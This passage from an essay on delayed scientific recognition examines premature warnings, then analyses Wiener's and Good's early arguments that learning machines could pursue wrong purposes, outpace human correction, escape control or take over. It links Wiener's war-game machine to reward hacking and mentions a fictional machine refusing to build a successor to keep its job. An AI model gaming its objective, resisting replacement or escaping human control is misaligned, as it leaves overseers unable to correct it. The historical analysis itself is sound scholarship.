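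The scores show no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, also describes a continuous range from mild cases to extreme ones. Any rate of delayed recognition therefore depends on where one draws the line. But long delays followed by wide uptake are rare on any reasonable definition. Glänzel and Garfield, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), found that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. One of their exceptions received a single citation in 1984 and then 128 after 1988. Van Raan had earlier found that the chance of a paper waking from a deep sleep falls steeply the longer the sleep lasts.

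Another approach comes closer to Stent's idea of a connection. It treats two papers as loosely linked when later authors start citing them together. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) reports a search of about 940 million pairs of articles for links that formed late and then became common. The search found 1,196, or roughly one in 800,000. That figure exaggerates how rare delayed links are, because most pairs of papers never become an important combination.

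Citation counts don't show why a paper waited. The top-scoring papers in Ke and colleagues' data often became important in a different discipline from the one they appeared in. That would fit Stent's account if the second discipline had knowledge that the first lacked, but it would also fit a method that had to wait for better instruments. One of the top papers is Karl Pearson's 1901 article on what statisticians now call principal component analysis, a way to summarize many measurements with a few. Its citations rose sharply around 2000. But Harold Hotelling had independently developed the method by 1933, and researchers used it for decades without citing Pearson much, so the idea waited far less time than the paper did.

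Some delays may be due to chance. *A mathematical theory of citing* describes a simulation in which scientists choose recent papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. The simulated scientists don't judge ideas or resent rivals, yet some papers still go almost unnoticed for ten years and then become widely cited. Researchers should therefore check whether chance alone could produce a late citation peak before attributing it to prematurity or resistance.

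### Why a history of vindicated ideas is misleading

Glänzel and Garfield's figure counts research as significant only if scientists eventually cited it a lot, so it leaves out any correct idea that everybody ignored forever. Lederberg thought it worse to be ignored than to be disputed, and no citation study can detect the worst cases of being ignored.

Hook's 2002 collection on prematurity began with the question of why scientists reject some discoveries that later prove valid. This leaves out the rejected ideas that later proved wrong. The question is a good one for studying what causes resistance, but the answers are misleading when people use them to judge whether resistance is usually a mistake. *The puzzle of scientific progress*, for example, cites John Snow on cholera and Alfred Wegener on continental drift, and treats resistance as a barrier that persistent people have to overcome.

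Suppose that scientists in some field hear 1,000 bold claims, of which 50 are correct. They resist 20 of the correct claims and 855 of the 950 incorrect ones. Only about 2 percent of the 875 claims they resisted were correct, so resistance was a very good guide. Now suppose they had resisted the same 20 correct claims but only 20 incorrect ones. Half of the resisted claims would then have been correct, making resistance no better a guide than a coin toss. A historian who collects only vindicated ideas would find the same 20 cases of mistaken resistance in both scenarios.

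Such a history is also an unreliable guide to how often scientists resist correct ideas. Historians tend to leave out ideas that everyone accepted at once, because they make dull stories. Smale's slides include one, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians welcomed immediately because it worked within a framework they already had. The standard examples of resistance can also look weaker when examined closely. Lederberg listed three outstanding ones in biology, those of Mendel, Avery and McClintock, but accepted only Mendel's without reservation. He had long argued with Stent about Avery. He wrote that no one doubted McClintock's data on maize, and that unproductive speculation had overshadowed the brilliant parts of her interpretations.

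Nearly all the ideas in Barber's cases were later vindicated too. The cases show that status, specialty and religion have made scientists oppose good work, but not how often opposition was a mistake, and Barber did not claim that they did. To find that out, someone would have to collect a field's bold claims at a given date, right and wrong, record which ones met resistance, and see which proved correct.

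The same caution applies to Wiener and Good, whose warnings attract interest now partly because of what happened later. Other confident statements about machines from those years held up less well. In 1965, the year of Good's essay, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They could not do so by 1985, so a researcher who doubted all three men in 1965 would have been right about Simon's date.

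## Can a warning be premature, or only a discovery?

Avery made a claim about what a substance was, which other chemists could check, whereas Simon predicted what people would manage to build by a certain date. A warning usually contains both kinds of claim, along with a request that people act on them.

Stent designed his test for findings, so applying it to a warning requires first splitting the warning into three claims. The mechanism is the claim that if people do one thing, another will follow. The forecast is the claim that people will do it. The harm is the claim that the result would be bad enough to be worth preventing. Any one of these can lack a connection to accepted knowledge while the others have one, and different experts often judge them.

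In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. By 1974 one estimate put the loss at 6 percent. But airlines bought only a few such planes, so the loss never happened. Other chemists could follow the mechanism, so Johnston's chemistry wasn't premature. He wasn't exactly wrong either, because his warning depended on the fleet being built.

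Stent's test is least useful for forecasts. No field knows what people will build in thirty years the way chemists know what dissolves in water, so nearly every long-range forecast would fail the test. A better question is whether a forecast's conditions already exist or are at least developing.

Three cases from physics and chemistry show how much the parts can differ. Only the last was a warning in the full sense.

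### Noddack and the splitting of uranium

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium, then the heaviest known element, with neutrons. The uranium gave off several new kinds of radioactivity, one with a half-life of 13 minutes. The group chemically compared the source of the 13-minute radioactivity with most of the elements from lead up to uranium, found no match, and suggested that they might have made element 93.

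The German chemist Ida Noddack replied the same year (full translation in Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares, 2025, *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções*). She objected that Fermi had skipped polonium and had no good reason to stop at lead. She also tried Fermi's separation on a solution of nearly all the stable elements, and many of them settled out with manganese dioxide, as the supposed element 93 had in Fermi's experiment. She added that a heavy nucleus hit by neutrons might break into several large pieces, which would be ordinary elements far from uranium in the periodic table.

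Fermi's group responded to part of the chemical criticism by ruling out polonium. They did nothing about the other suggestion, which had no support in the physics of the time. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains that physicists pictured a neutron knocking one small cluster of particles out of a nucleus while the rest took no part. The cluster then had to get through an electrical barrier, and by George Gamow's 1928 theory, the probability of its getting through fell steeply with its size. By this theory, a split into two equal halves was 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely as the ejection of an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons.

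So accepted physics implied that Noddack was wrong, and nobody could say how she might be right, because two steps were missing. Niels Bohr supplied one in 1936, when he proposed that a captured neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch supplied the other over Christmas 1938, when they treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid that can wobble. Surface tension holds such a drop together, but repulsion between the protons weakens that tension. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), Meitner and Frisch estimated that the tension would vanish at an atomic number of around 100. Uranium's atomic number is 92, so the energy from one neutron could be enough to split the nucleus.

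Meitner and Frisch were explaining new evidence. In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had just found barium, atomic number 56, in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. By mid-January 1939 Frisch had detected the fragments of the split nuclei directly. Noddack's idea had waited a little over four years, but physicists accepted it within weeks of getting the missing steps, as Stent's account predicts. Hahn and Strassmann's chemistry arrived at almost the same time, though, so the missing steps alone don't explain the change. The idea looked simple in hindsight. According to Segrè in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, Bohr's reaction was "Oh what idiots we all have been!"

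There is some evidence for Barber's kind of explanation too. Segrè, who was in Fermi's group, confirms that physicists in Rome, Berlin and Paris knew of Noddack's article. She and her husband had earlier announced an element that nobody could confirm, and according to Cordeiro and colleagues, many people thought her a Nazi and disliked her. But she was an eminent chemist, with four Nobel nominations between 1932 and 1937, and Cordeiro and colleagues consider the lack of a coherent physical picture the strongest reason for the neglect. Hahn gave the same reason in the printed version of his Nobel lecture, writing that her objection had seemed "in opposition to all physical views of nuclear physics". In *On the Discovery of Fission*, a letter in Inference, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein quotes the passage and points out that Noddack offered no mechanism and didn't consider where the energy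 would come from.

She could have. Physicists already had the figures to show that splitting uranium would release a great deal of energy, although apparently nobody used them that way until Meitner and Frisch at Christmas 1938. They could also have found fission by accident. Fermi's group ran nearly the right experiment but covered the uranium with aluminum foil, which stopped the fragments. A Swiss group reportedly saw the large electrical pulses that fragments produce and blamed the detector. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium, and Meitner told him to throw the result in the garbage. In a later letter, *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, Pearson (2015) notes that Fermi had been careful about element 93, but his successors took it for granted as the anomalies piled up.

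Noddack's paper contained half of a mechanism but no warning, since she did not mention energy or weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard had the other half. He was looking for a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that reacts releases neutrons that set off more reactions, but he did not know of a nucleus that would do it. Pearson thinks Szilard would surely have followed up Noddack's suggestion if he had seen it, but she had published in a chemistry journal that few physicists read. Most leading physicists also doubted that nuclear energy would be usable. The Nuclear Museum reports that Ernest Rutherford called the idea "moonshine".

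### Callendar and carbon dioxide

Guy Callendar was a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time. In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he calculated that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century by burning fuel. He thought this was warming the world by about 0.03 °C per decade, according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*.

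Archer (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, divides the paper into three arguments. The first is that carbon dioxide in the air had risen between about 1900 and 1935. The second is that more carbon dioxide should warm the ground, because it absorbs heat from the earth and sends some back. The third is that thermometers showed the world had been getting warmer.

Meteorologists had two standard objections to any such theory. One was that the water vapor and carbon dioxide already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat they could, so adding more would change little. The other was that the oceans would soon soak up the extra gas. Callendar answered the second by arguing that deep water takes thousands of years to turn over (he used 2,000 and 5,000; a modern estimate is about 1,000), so most of the gas would stay in the air for a long time. Archer thinks he was ahead of Roger Revelle and Hans Suess,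 who concluded two decades later that the ocean would take up carbon dioxide in about ten years. But this was the least developed part of the paper. When a reviewer asked for more, Callendar replied that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as everything else and that there was no room to print them. Those notes may have contained part of the missing connection.

Other people later supplied most of the missing reasoning. The objection about absorption fails because heat finally escapes to space from high, thin, dry air, where extra carbon dioxide still makes a difference. Gilbert Plass worked through the absorption with a computer and better data in 1956. Charles Keeling began continuous measurements in 1958, and they soon showed carbon dioxide rising from year to year, so the oceans could not be absorbing all of it. As Archer explains, Callendar and Plass both wrongly held the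 temperature of the air fixed while calculating that of the ground, and left out the additional water vapor that warmer air carries. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald corrected this in a model published in 1967, so completing the chain of reasoning took about thirty years.

Callendar also met resistance of the kind Barber described. Perkowitz (2021), in *The unconventional scientist who predicted that rising carbon dioxide levels would change the climate*, writes that meteorologists dismissed him as a "non-expert". His best-known critic, the leading meteorologist Sir George Simpson, called the match between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence". Callendar was right about the mechanism, but Simpson's view of the temperature records was probably closer to the truth. According to Archer, researchers now think that human influence did not stand out from natural variation until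 the 1970s, so most of the warming that Callendar had found must have had other causes.

The paper hardly counts as a warning, because someone who accepted every word of it in 1938 would have had no reason to burn less coal. Callendar assumed that people would go on burning fuel at a constant rate, but they burned more and more. He also thought that a little warming would do no damage.

### Molina, Rowland and the ozone layer

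Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular because they are unreactive. They don't burn or poison people, which made them good refrigerants and spray-can propellants. By 1968, annual sales of the cans had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that the same unreactivity that made CFCs safe on the ground would lead them to destroy ozone.

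The amount of CFCs in the lower atmosphere roughly matched everything that factories had ever made, so nothing seemed to be removing them. They barely dissolve in water, so rain doesn't wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere doesn't break them up. They must therefore drift upward. At 20 to 40 kilometers they meet ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths, which splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

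Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule (O₃) in the first reaction and comes out of the second unchanged, so it can destroy another. Chemists already believed that nitrogen oxides limit natural ozone through a similar cycle, and they had measured how fast the reactions go. Chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with an oxygen atom about six times as fast as its nitrogen counterpart does.

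Molina and Rowland could also show that the effect would be large. If factories kept producing CFCs at the 1972 rate, the gas would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimeter of ground. Natural sources supply the nitrogen cycle with between 25 and 150 million molecules of nitric oxide per second over the same area.

The mechanism therefore had no missing step. Some quantities were not well known, such as how fast air mixes upward, and the obvious objection was that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. But scientists took the argument seriously at once. The US National Academy of Sciences endorsed its main points in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans two years later.

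The forecast was easy to support, because American production of such gases had grown by 8.7 percent a year through the 1960s. The harm was also clear enough, since doctors knew that ultraviolet light damages skin. Even so, governments responded much more slowly than chemists. Rowland (1987), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, dates the international agreement to control CFC emissions to September 1987, thirteen years after the paper. British scientists had already reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985.

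Molina and Rowland had not predicted the ozone hole. They based their calculations entirely on reactions between gases, and said that almost nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surfaces of particles. Reactions on cloud particles turned out to be the main cause of the hole. So even the best connected of these claims missed where and how the worst damage would occur, and understated the danger.

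### Did a connection bring acceptance?

| | Noddack, 1934 | Callendar, 1938 | Molina and Rowland, 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Contradicted nuclear theory | Contradicted common views of absorption and the oceans | Followed from accepted chemistry |
| Forecast | None | Fuel use stays constant | CFC production continues |
| Harm | None | None; a little warming seemed fine | More ultraviolet light at the ground |
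| Years until scientists broadly accepted the mechanism | Over 4 | About 30 | About 2 |

The last row is rough, especially for Callendar, since climate scientists did not change their minds in any single year. But as Stent would expect, scientists accepted the connected claim fastest, and the other two only after somebody had supplied the missing steps. The gap between four years and thirty also shows that Stent's test can't predict how long a step will stay missing. Several strong laboratories were already working on uranium, and a two-week experiment could settle the question, while climate researchers had to wait for computers and years of measurements.

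Barber could also explain much of this pattern. Molina and Rowland were chemists writing about chemistry, while Noddack was a chemist telling physicists about the nucleus, and Callendar was an engineer with no position in meteorology. In these cases the least connected claims also came from outsiders, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. Strassmann's barium helps a little, because he worked in Meitner's laboratory and had a measurement instead of a conjecture, and she still rejected it on physical grounds. A better comparison would need outsiders with well-connected claims and established insiders with unconnected ones.

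Three chosen cases also can't show how often an unconnected warning is right. Historians still write about all of these people because they were right about the mechanism. The row for acceptance covers only the mechanism, and in the ozone case, where scientists agreed quickly, most of the delay came afterward.

### Is it more costly to ignore a warning?

Polanyi thought that suppressing some good work for a time was justified. It probably was for a theory about gases on solid surfaces, which was as true in the 1950s as it had been in 1916. But a danger may get worse while scientists wait. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that once any loss of ozone was visible, it would probably keep growing for some time even if people cut their emissions. Waiting to see the damage before acting therefore meant committing the world to decades more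 of it.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking if the warning has more than a 1 percent chance of being correct. A claim about the ozone layer with a 2 percent chance of being right could therefore justify a ban, even though a claim about the structure of a crystal with the same chance may not be worth an afternoon of a researcher's time. On this view, Stent's advice to ignore unconnected claims is bad advice when the claims are about dangers.

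But without a mechanism, the 2 percent is little more than a guess, and so are the estimate of the loss and the assumption that the precaution would work. A connection makes a warning more believable, and it also helps people decide what to do. A government alarmed by Noddack's paper in 1934 would not have known what to ban. In 1974, governments knew which gases to restrict and roughly how long the effect would take to fade.

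Acting on poorly connected claims can also kill people. Hook describes how the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS and blamed drug use. The South African government followed Duesberg's view and held back spending on prevention and treatment, which led to more than 300,000 avoidable deaths. This is strong evidence against letting governments pick whichever dissenting scientist suits them, but weaker evidence against heeding alarms, because Duesberg mostly offered reassurance. The government ignored a well-connected warning that a virus was spreading and would kill people, in favor of a claim that didn't fit what doctors knew. Still, officials with limited money can't take every precaution, and a false alarm can also crowd out a true one.

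Much of the disagreement goes away if people separate investigating a warning from acting on it. Checking a claim may take far less money and effort than banning a product. Frisch's experiment took less than two weeks, and Pearson thinks it would have been no harder in 1935. When a test takes so little work and the stakes are high, Polanyi's worry about wasted effort is a weak reason not to run it.

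Fission, however, is a weak example to use in arguing for checking early. Bernstein thinks the physicists who ignored Noddack "did us all a favor", because a nuclear arms race that began in 1934 might have ended in a German victory. Pearson is less sure, and thinks an earlier discovery could have either brought nuclear war sooner or frightened everyone out of fighting and left the Nazis in power. Nobody can settle that now. But fission became a weapon only because physicists learned how to use it, whereas CFCs were drifting up to the ozone layer whether or not any chemist had noticed. The case for investigating early is much stronger for a danger like CFCs, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding it.

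## What exactly did Wiener and Good claim?

People would have to deliberately build the machines that Wiener and Good described, as they did the atomic bomb, but the machines might cause harm that nobody intended, as CFCs did. Each man made several claims in a few pages. It helps to number them, because a reader could accept one and reject another, and some have much better support than others.

### Wiener's four claims

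Wiener's article in *Science* came from a lecture that he gave in Chicago in December 1959. It makes four main claims:

- W1: Learning machines act in ways that their makers did not foresee.
- W2: They act faster than people can understand and correct them.
- W3: A machine with the wrong purpose will achieve that purpose.
- W4: Full intelligence and full subservience do not go together.

Wiener began by attacking the assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Many people took this to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Arthur Samuel defended the assumption in his reply to Wiener four months later.

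Wiener based W1 on machines that play games. Opponents can learn to trick a machine with fixed weights, but old tricks may stop working on one that adjusts its weights from experience, as Samuel's checkers program did. People who had played against such machines reported original play, and Wiener thought the originality extended from the tactics to the weights. He granted that people can probably work out how any machine behaves eventually, but this might take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, or even generations. So W1 doesn't require a machine to break its program, because a machine can surprise its programmer while following every instruction.

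W2 is about timing. A fast machine may do harm before its operator can react, even if the off switch works. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has working muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. The operator likewise may not know when to use the switch until it is too late. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the counterspell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

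Wiener gave three main illustrations of W3. First, he thought it likely that learning machines would someday help decide when to push the button in a war. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because enough real wars of that kind to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win "on points". The second illustration is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner before he realized he should have stopped production six months earlier. The third is W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 on a magic paw and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

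Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition that they can't interfere matters. If the factory owner counted the unsold bottles every evening, he would lose only about a day's production to the wrong purpose. The disasters in Wiener's examples need both W2 and W3.

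Wiener's examples were a future war, an imaginary factory and some folk tales; none was a real machine that had pursued a wrong purpose. He also argued more generally that when two very different agents work together and one has only partly explained the goal to the other, the results will probably be unsatisfactory. That is plausible, but a skeptical engineer in 1960 could fairly have asked for a real example.

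W4 has the weakest support. Wiener argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because owners want slaves who are both clever enough to be useful and completely obedient. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. But Greek slaves had wishes of their own before any Roman bought them, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire them. The claim makes better sense on a more modest reading, in which a useful assistant has to exercise judgment and people who depend on that judgment give up some control, whether or not the assistant wants anything.

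W3 and W4 also call for different precautions. The machine in W3 does exactly what its makers told it to, so they could prevent the harm by describing their purpose better. That would not help much with a machine that has stopped obeying.

### How Wiener's view changed

In the early 1950s Wiener seemed to think the danger lay instead in how people would use machines. His popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950; revised 1954) discusses a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, imagined by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed *Cybernetics* for *Le Monde*. The machine would collect data on markets and public opinion, predict how people would behave, and make political decisions. Wiener replied in the revised edition that it was "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity by itself. The danger, he wrote, is "not from the machine itself but from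 what man makes of it", and he feared that a person or group would use it to control everyone else.

People still quote that line. An introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* cites it as an example of Wiener's faith in ideas over technology. On its own, the line might give the wrong impression that Wiener saw no danger in the machines themselves. A few pages later in the same chapter, he described two kinds of decision-making machine that ought to worry people. One kind can't learn and carries out orders literally, like the monkey's paw. The other can learn, like the genie in the *Arabian Nights* that a fisherman lets out of a bottle, and is "in no way" obliged to make the decisions its owners would have made.

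The chapter also has an early version of the problem of purposes. Wiener told of an American engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared only about its mechanism, not the music. He thought Americans had plenty of know-how but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He also pointed out that if designers let a chess machine learn without fixing the rules of chess, it might turn without notice into a machine that does something else.

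Wiener had gone further in an essay on the coming machine age, which *The New York Times* requested in 1949. According to *Norbert Wiener*, a post on the website Monoskop (dusan, 2013), the paper's Sunday editor asked for a rewrite, Wiener supplied one, and the paper never printed it. An independent scholar found the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012. In an excerpt that Vice reprinted, Wiener warned that every bit of independence people give to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes another line from the second draft, in which Wiener predicts that machines will do whatever people ask, even when people should have asked for something else.

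Wiener's drafts already contained W3 and something close to W4 eleven years before the *Science* article, so he did not begin by worrying only about people and later switch to machines. Two things did change, though.

First, the machines had improved. In the 1954 edition, Wiener wrote that the time was "not yet ripe" for a chess machine that learned, though it was probably not far off. By 1960 he could point to a checkers program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it. That is probably the main reason he no longer called such machines too crude to worry about.

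The second was the kind of machine he had in mind. The book described a literal-minded machine that couldn't learn, and a learning machine that was dangerous because it might decide things its own way. The war machine in the 1960 article is literal-minded and can also learn. It finds a strategy nobody has foreseen and uses it to get exactly what the rules of the game reward. This is much closer to what researchers now call reward hacking than either the paw or the genie was.

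*God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener's last book on the subject, with a preface dated August 1963, defines learning in a way that shows where a wrong purpose could enter. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some method, and people judge the results by a "criterion of merit". The system learns if it adjusts its method to do better by that criterion. In a game, the criterion is winning. Engineers now call such a criterion an objective. Nothing in the definition requires the objective to be a good one, so a machine that gets better at meeting a bad objective is still learning.

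Wiener also asks in the book whether a creator can play a serious game against something he has created. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he made. Wiener reasoned that the contest is pointless if God is omnipotent, and that God might lose if he is not. An inventor who plays against his own machine is not omnipotent, so he might lose too. Wiener also argued that machines can make other machines in their own image, but he was writing about machines that reproduce themselves, while Good's argument requires machines that design better ones.

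Even so, Wiener said in the preface that he was keeping the ideas of his earlier book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which had also treated armies and corporations as machines, with people as the parts. He thought these organizations could follow instructions as literally, and as dangerously, as machines made of metal.

### Good's argument

Wiener's first three claims apply, at least in a small way, to machines that existed in 1960. Good wrote about a machine that did not exist. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the whole argument in one paragraph, which contains four claims:

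- G1: An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
- G2: Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
- G3: An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
- G4: The first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

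Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. A definition can't be false, but this one leaves open whether anybody can build such a machine. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it follows almost directly that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good's next claim, that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", is a much bigger step. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he didn't say how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to design.

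Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale, and each machine designs a better one, as G2 requires. If the gains are 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, every machine is better than the last, but none reaches 120. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and Good gave no argument that they wouldn't. Even if the gains did shrink, people would still be far behind, because by G1 the first machine is already far ahead of them. The question of control in G4 therefore doesn't depend on G3, although an explosion would make it more urgent.

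Good did answer two objections. The first came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself by adding new equipment bit by bit. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the price. He gave no calculation for this, and he came no closer to estimating how hard it would be to get from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence.

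G4 is circular. People are supposed to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they can rely on its answer only if it is already honest and cooperative, which is a large part of what they wanted to achieve. Good may have meant that a machine that starts out docile could help people keep it that way, but someone would still have to make it docile in the first place, and the chapter does not explain how. G4 also conflicts with W4. If Wiener was right that complete intelligence rules out complete subservience, then the most intelligent machine ever built is unlikely to be docile.

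Good does not seem to have been answering Wiener. The two had been in touch by 1959, when Good mentioned in a lecture something Wiener had told him about the history of artificial neurons. But the 1965 chapter has more than a hundred references, including two to Samuel, and none to Wiener.

### The rest of the chapter

Most of the chapter is about the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons active together. Good added smaller groups he called subassemblies. When an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for a while and make related assemblies more likely to fire next, so one thought leads to another. Good suggested that the meaning of a statement is physically present in the subassemblies it leaves active.

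He thought a machine would need something similar to keep the number of links down. Suppose a person can express each idea in 100 different ways. A machine that stored wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two ideas, while a machine that stored meanings would need only one. Good therefore expected the first ultraintelligent machine to handle ordinary language very well. He also expected it to contain a huge artificial neural network, with vast numbers of parts working at once, and to learn partly from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He thought the parts might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. Except for the transmitters, his description fits the large AI systems of the 2020s fairly well.

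But the theory of subassemblies has little to do with G3. It concerns how to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good said that such machines would design all the later ones ("who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"). If the brain theory turned out to be wrong, the argument for an explosion would be unaffected. A reader in 1965 would have found a great deal of neuroscience in the chapter but very little about whether an explosion would happen.

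In his conclusions, Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was. He had been more optimistic about a lesser goal in an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided that people managed it within a century at all. That range runs from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. The missed dates count against Good's judgment of how hard the problem was, but not against G2 or G3, which concern what would happen after someone succeeded.

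### Was Good warning anyone?

Good's chapter opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Taken alone, this is a call to build the machine quickly, the opposite of a warning.

He didn't explain the sentence directly, but later in the chapter he wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects this to the nuclear arms race and to Good's war work. As a codebreaker, Good had helped build and run some of the first electronic computers, so he had seen machines help save a country. This is a reasonable guess about his motives, but Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, pieced it together after Good's death.

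Good also estimated what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. He started from an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or £10¹⁷. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build one. If his valuation is right, spending that much makes sense even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

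Yet in the same passage Good wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be negative, because the human race might become redundant. By the same arithmetic, a tiny chance of losing a megakeynes would justify spending a great deal to avoid it. Good noticed the problem and moved on to other ethical questions, such as whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete.

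Good's 1959 lecture reads more like a warning. It already describes the explosion, in which people use a good enough machine, built at a cost of perhaps $100 million, to design a better one, and machines soon handle all the problems of science and technology. Good wrote that this might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". This is close to the point Wiener made about purposes in his article a year later, but Good treated the aim as something people could simply give the machines. He did not discuss what would happen if people described it badly.

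The lecture also contains practical advice missing from the famous paragraph of 1965. Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was nearly big enough to set off the explosion. People would then go quickly from having no very good machines to having many extremely good ones. He therefore favored research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

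In the 1965 chapter, the warning is mostly a condition attached to a recommendation. The mechanism is G2 and G3, the forecast is a machine by 2000, and Good presents harm only as a possibility, alongside a very large benefit. According to Barrat, people who quote the famous paragraph usually omit both the opening sentence and the proviso about docility. Omitting the opening sentence makes Good look less enthusiastic than he was, and omitting the proviso makes him look less worried.

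### Good's change of mind

In 1998, when Good was in his eighties, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. He wrote one in a playful third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat learned of the biography from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant at Virginia Tech, who told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She later gave Barrat a copy.

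In the passage that Barrat quotes, Good recalls the first sentence of his chapter, which he wrote during the Cold War, and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He also thinks that "we are lemmings" and that international competition leaves people unable to prevent the machines from taking over.

The evidence is thin. It consists of a few sentences in a document that few people had seen, and Good, a statistician who had spent his career on degrees of belief, probably chose the word "suspects" deliberately. Barrat also had a reason to emphasize the evidence, since he already believed that the intelligence explosion would end badly and was pleased to find that Good agreed. But the words are Good's own, and Pendleton had described the change before Barrat read them.

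Barrat calls Good's change of mind a U-turn, which is a little too strong, because Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965. He still expected machines to surpass people and take over. He had changed his estimate of whether that would benefit anyone, and he had a new reason for pessimism. In 1965 he thought the outcome depended on whether the machine was docile. By 1998 he thought rival countries would go ahead regardless, so a warning might not stop them even if they believed it.

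## How did researchers respond, and was it resistance?

Good came to doubt that a warning would stop anyone, even people who believed it. Wiener had a more basic problem, because the engineer best placed to judge his warning told readers of *Science* that it was wrong.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel's answer appeared on 16 September 1960. Its main steps, from the passages in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, are these:

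1. A machine is not a genie, and it has no will.
2. Apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in.
3. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer wrote.
4. It can't do anything until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
5. Anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

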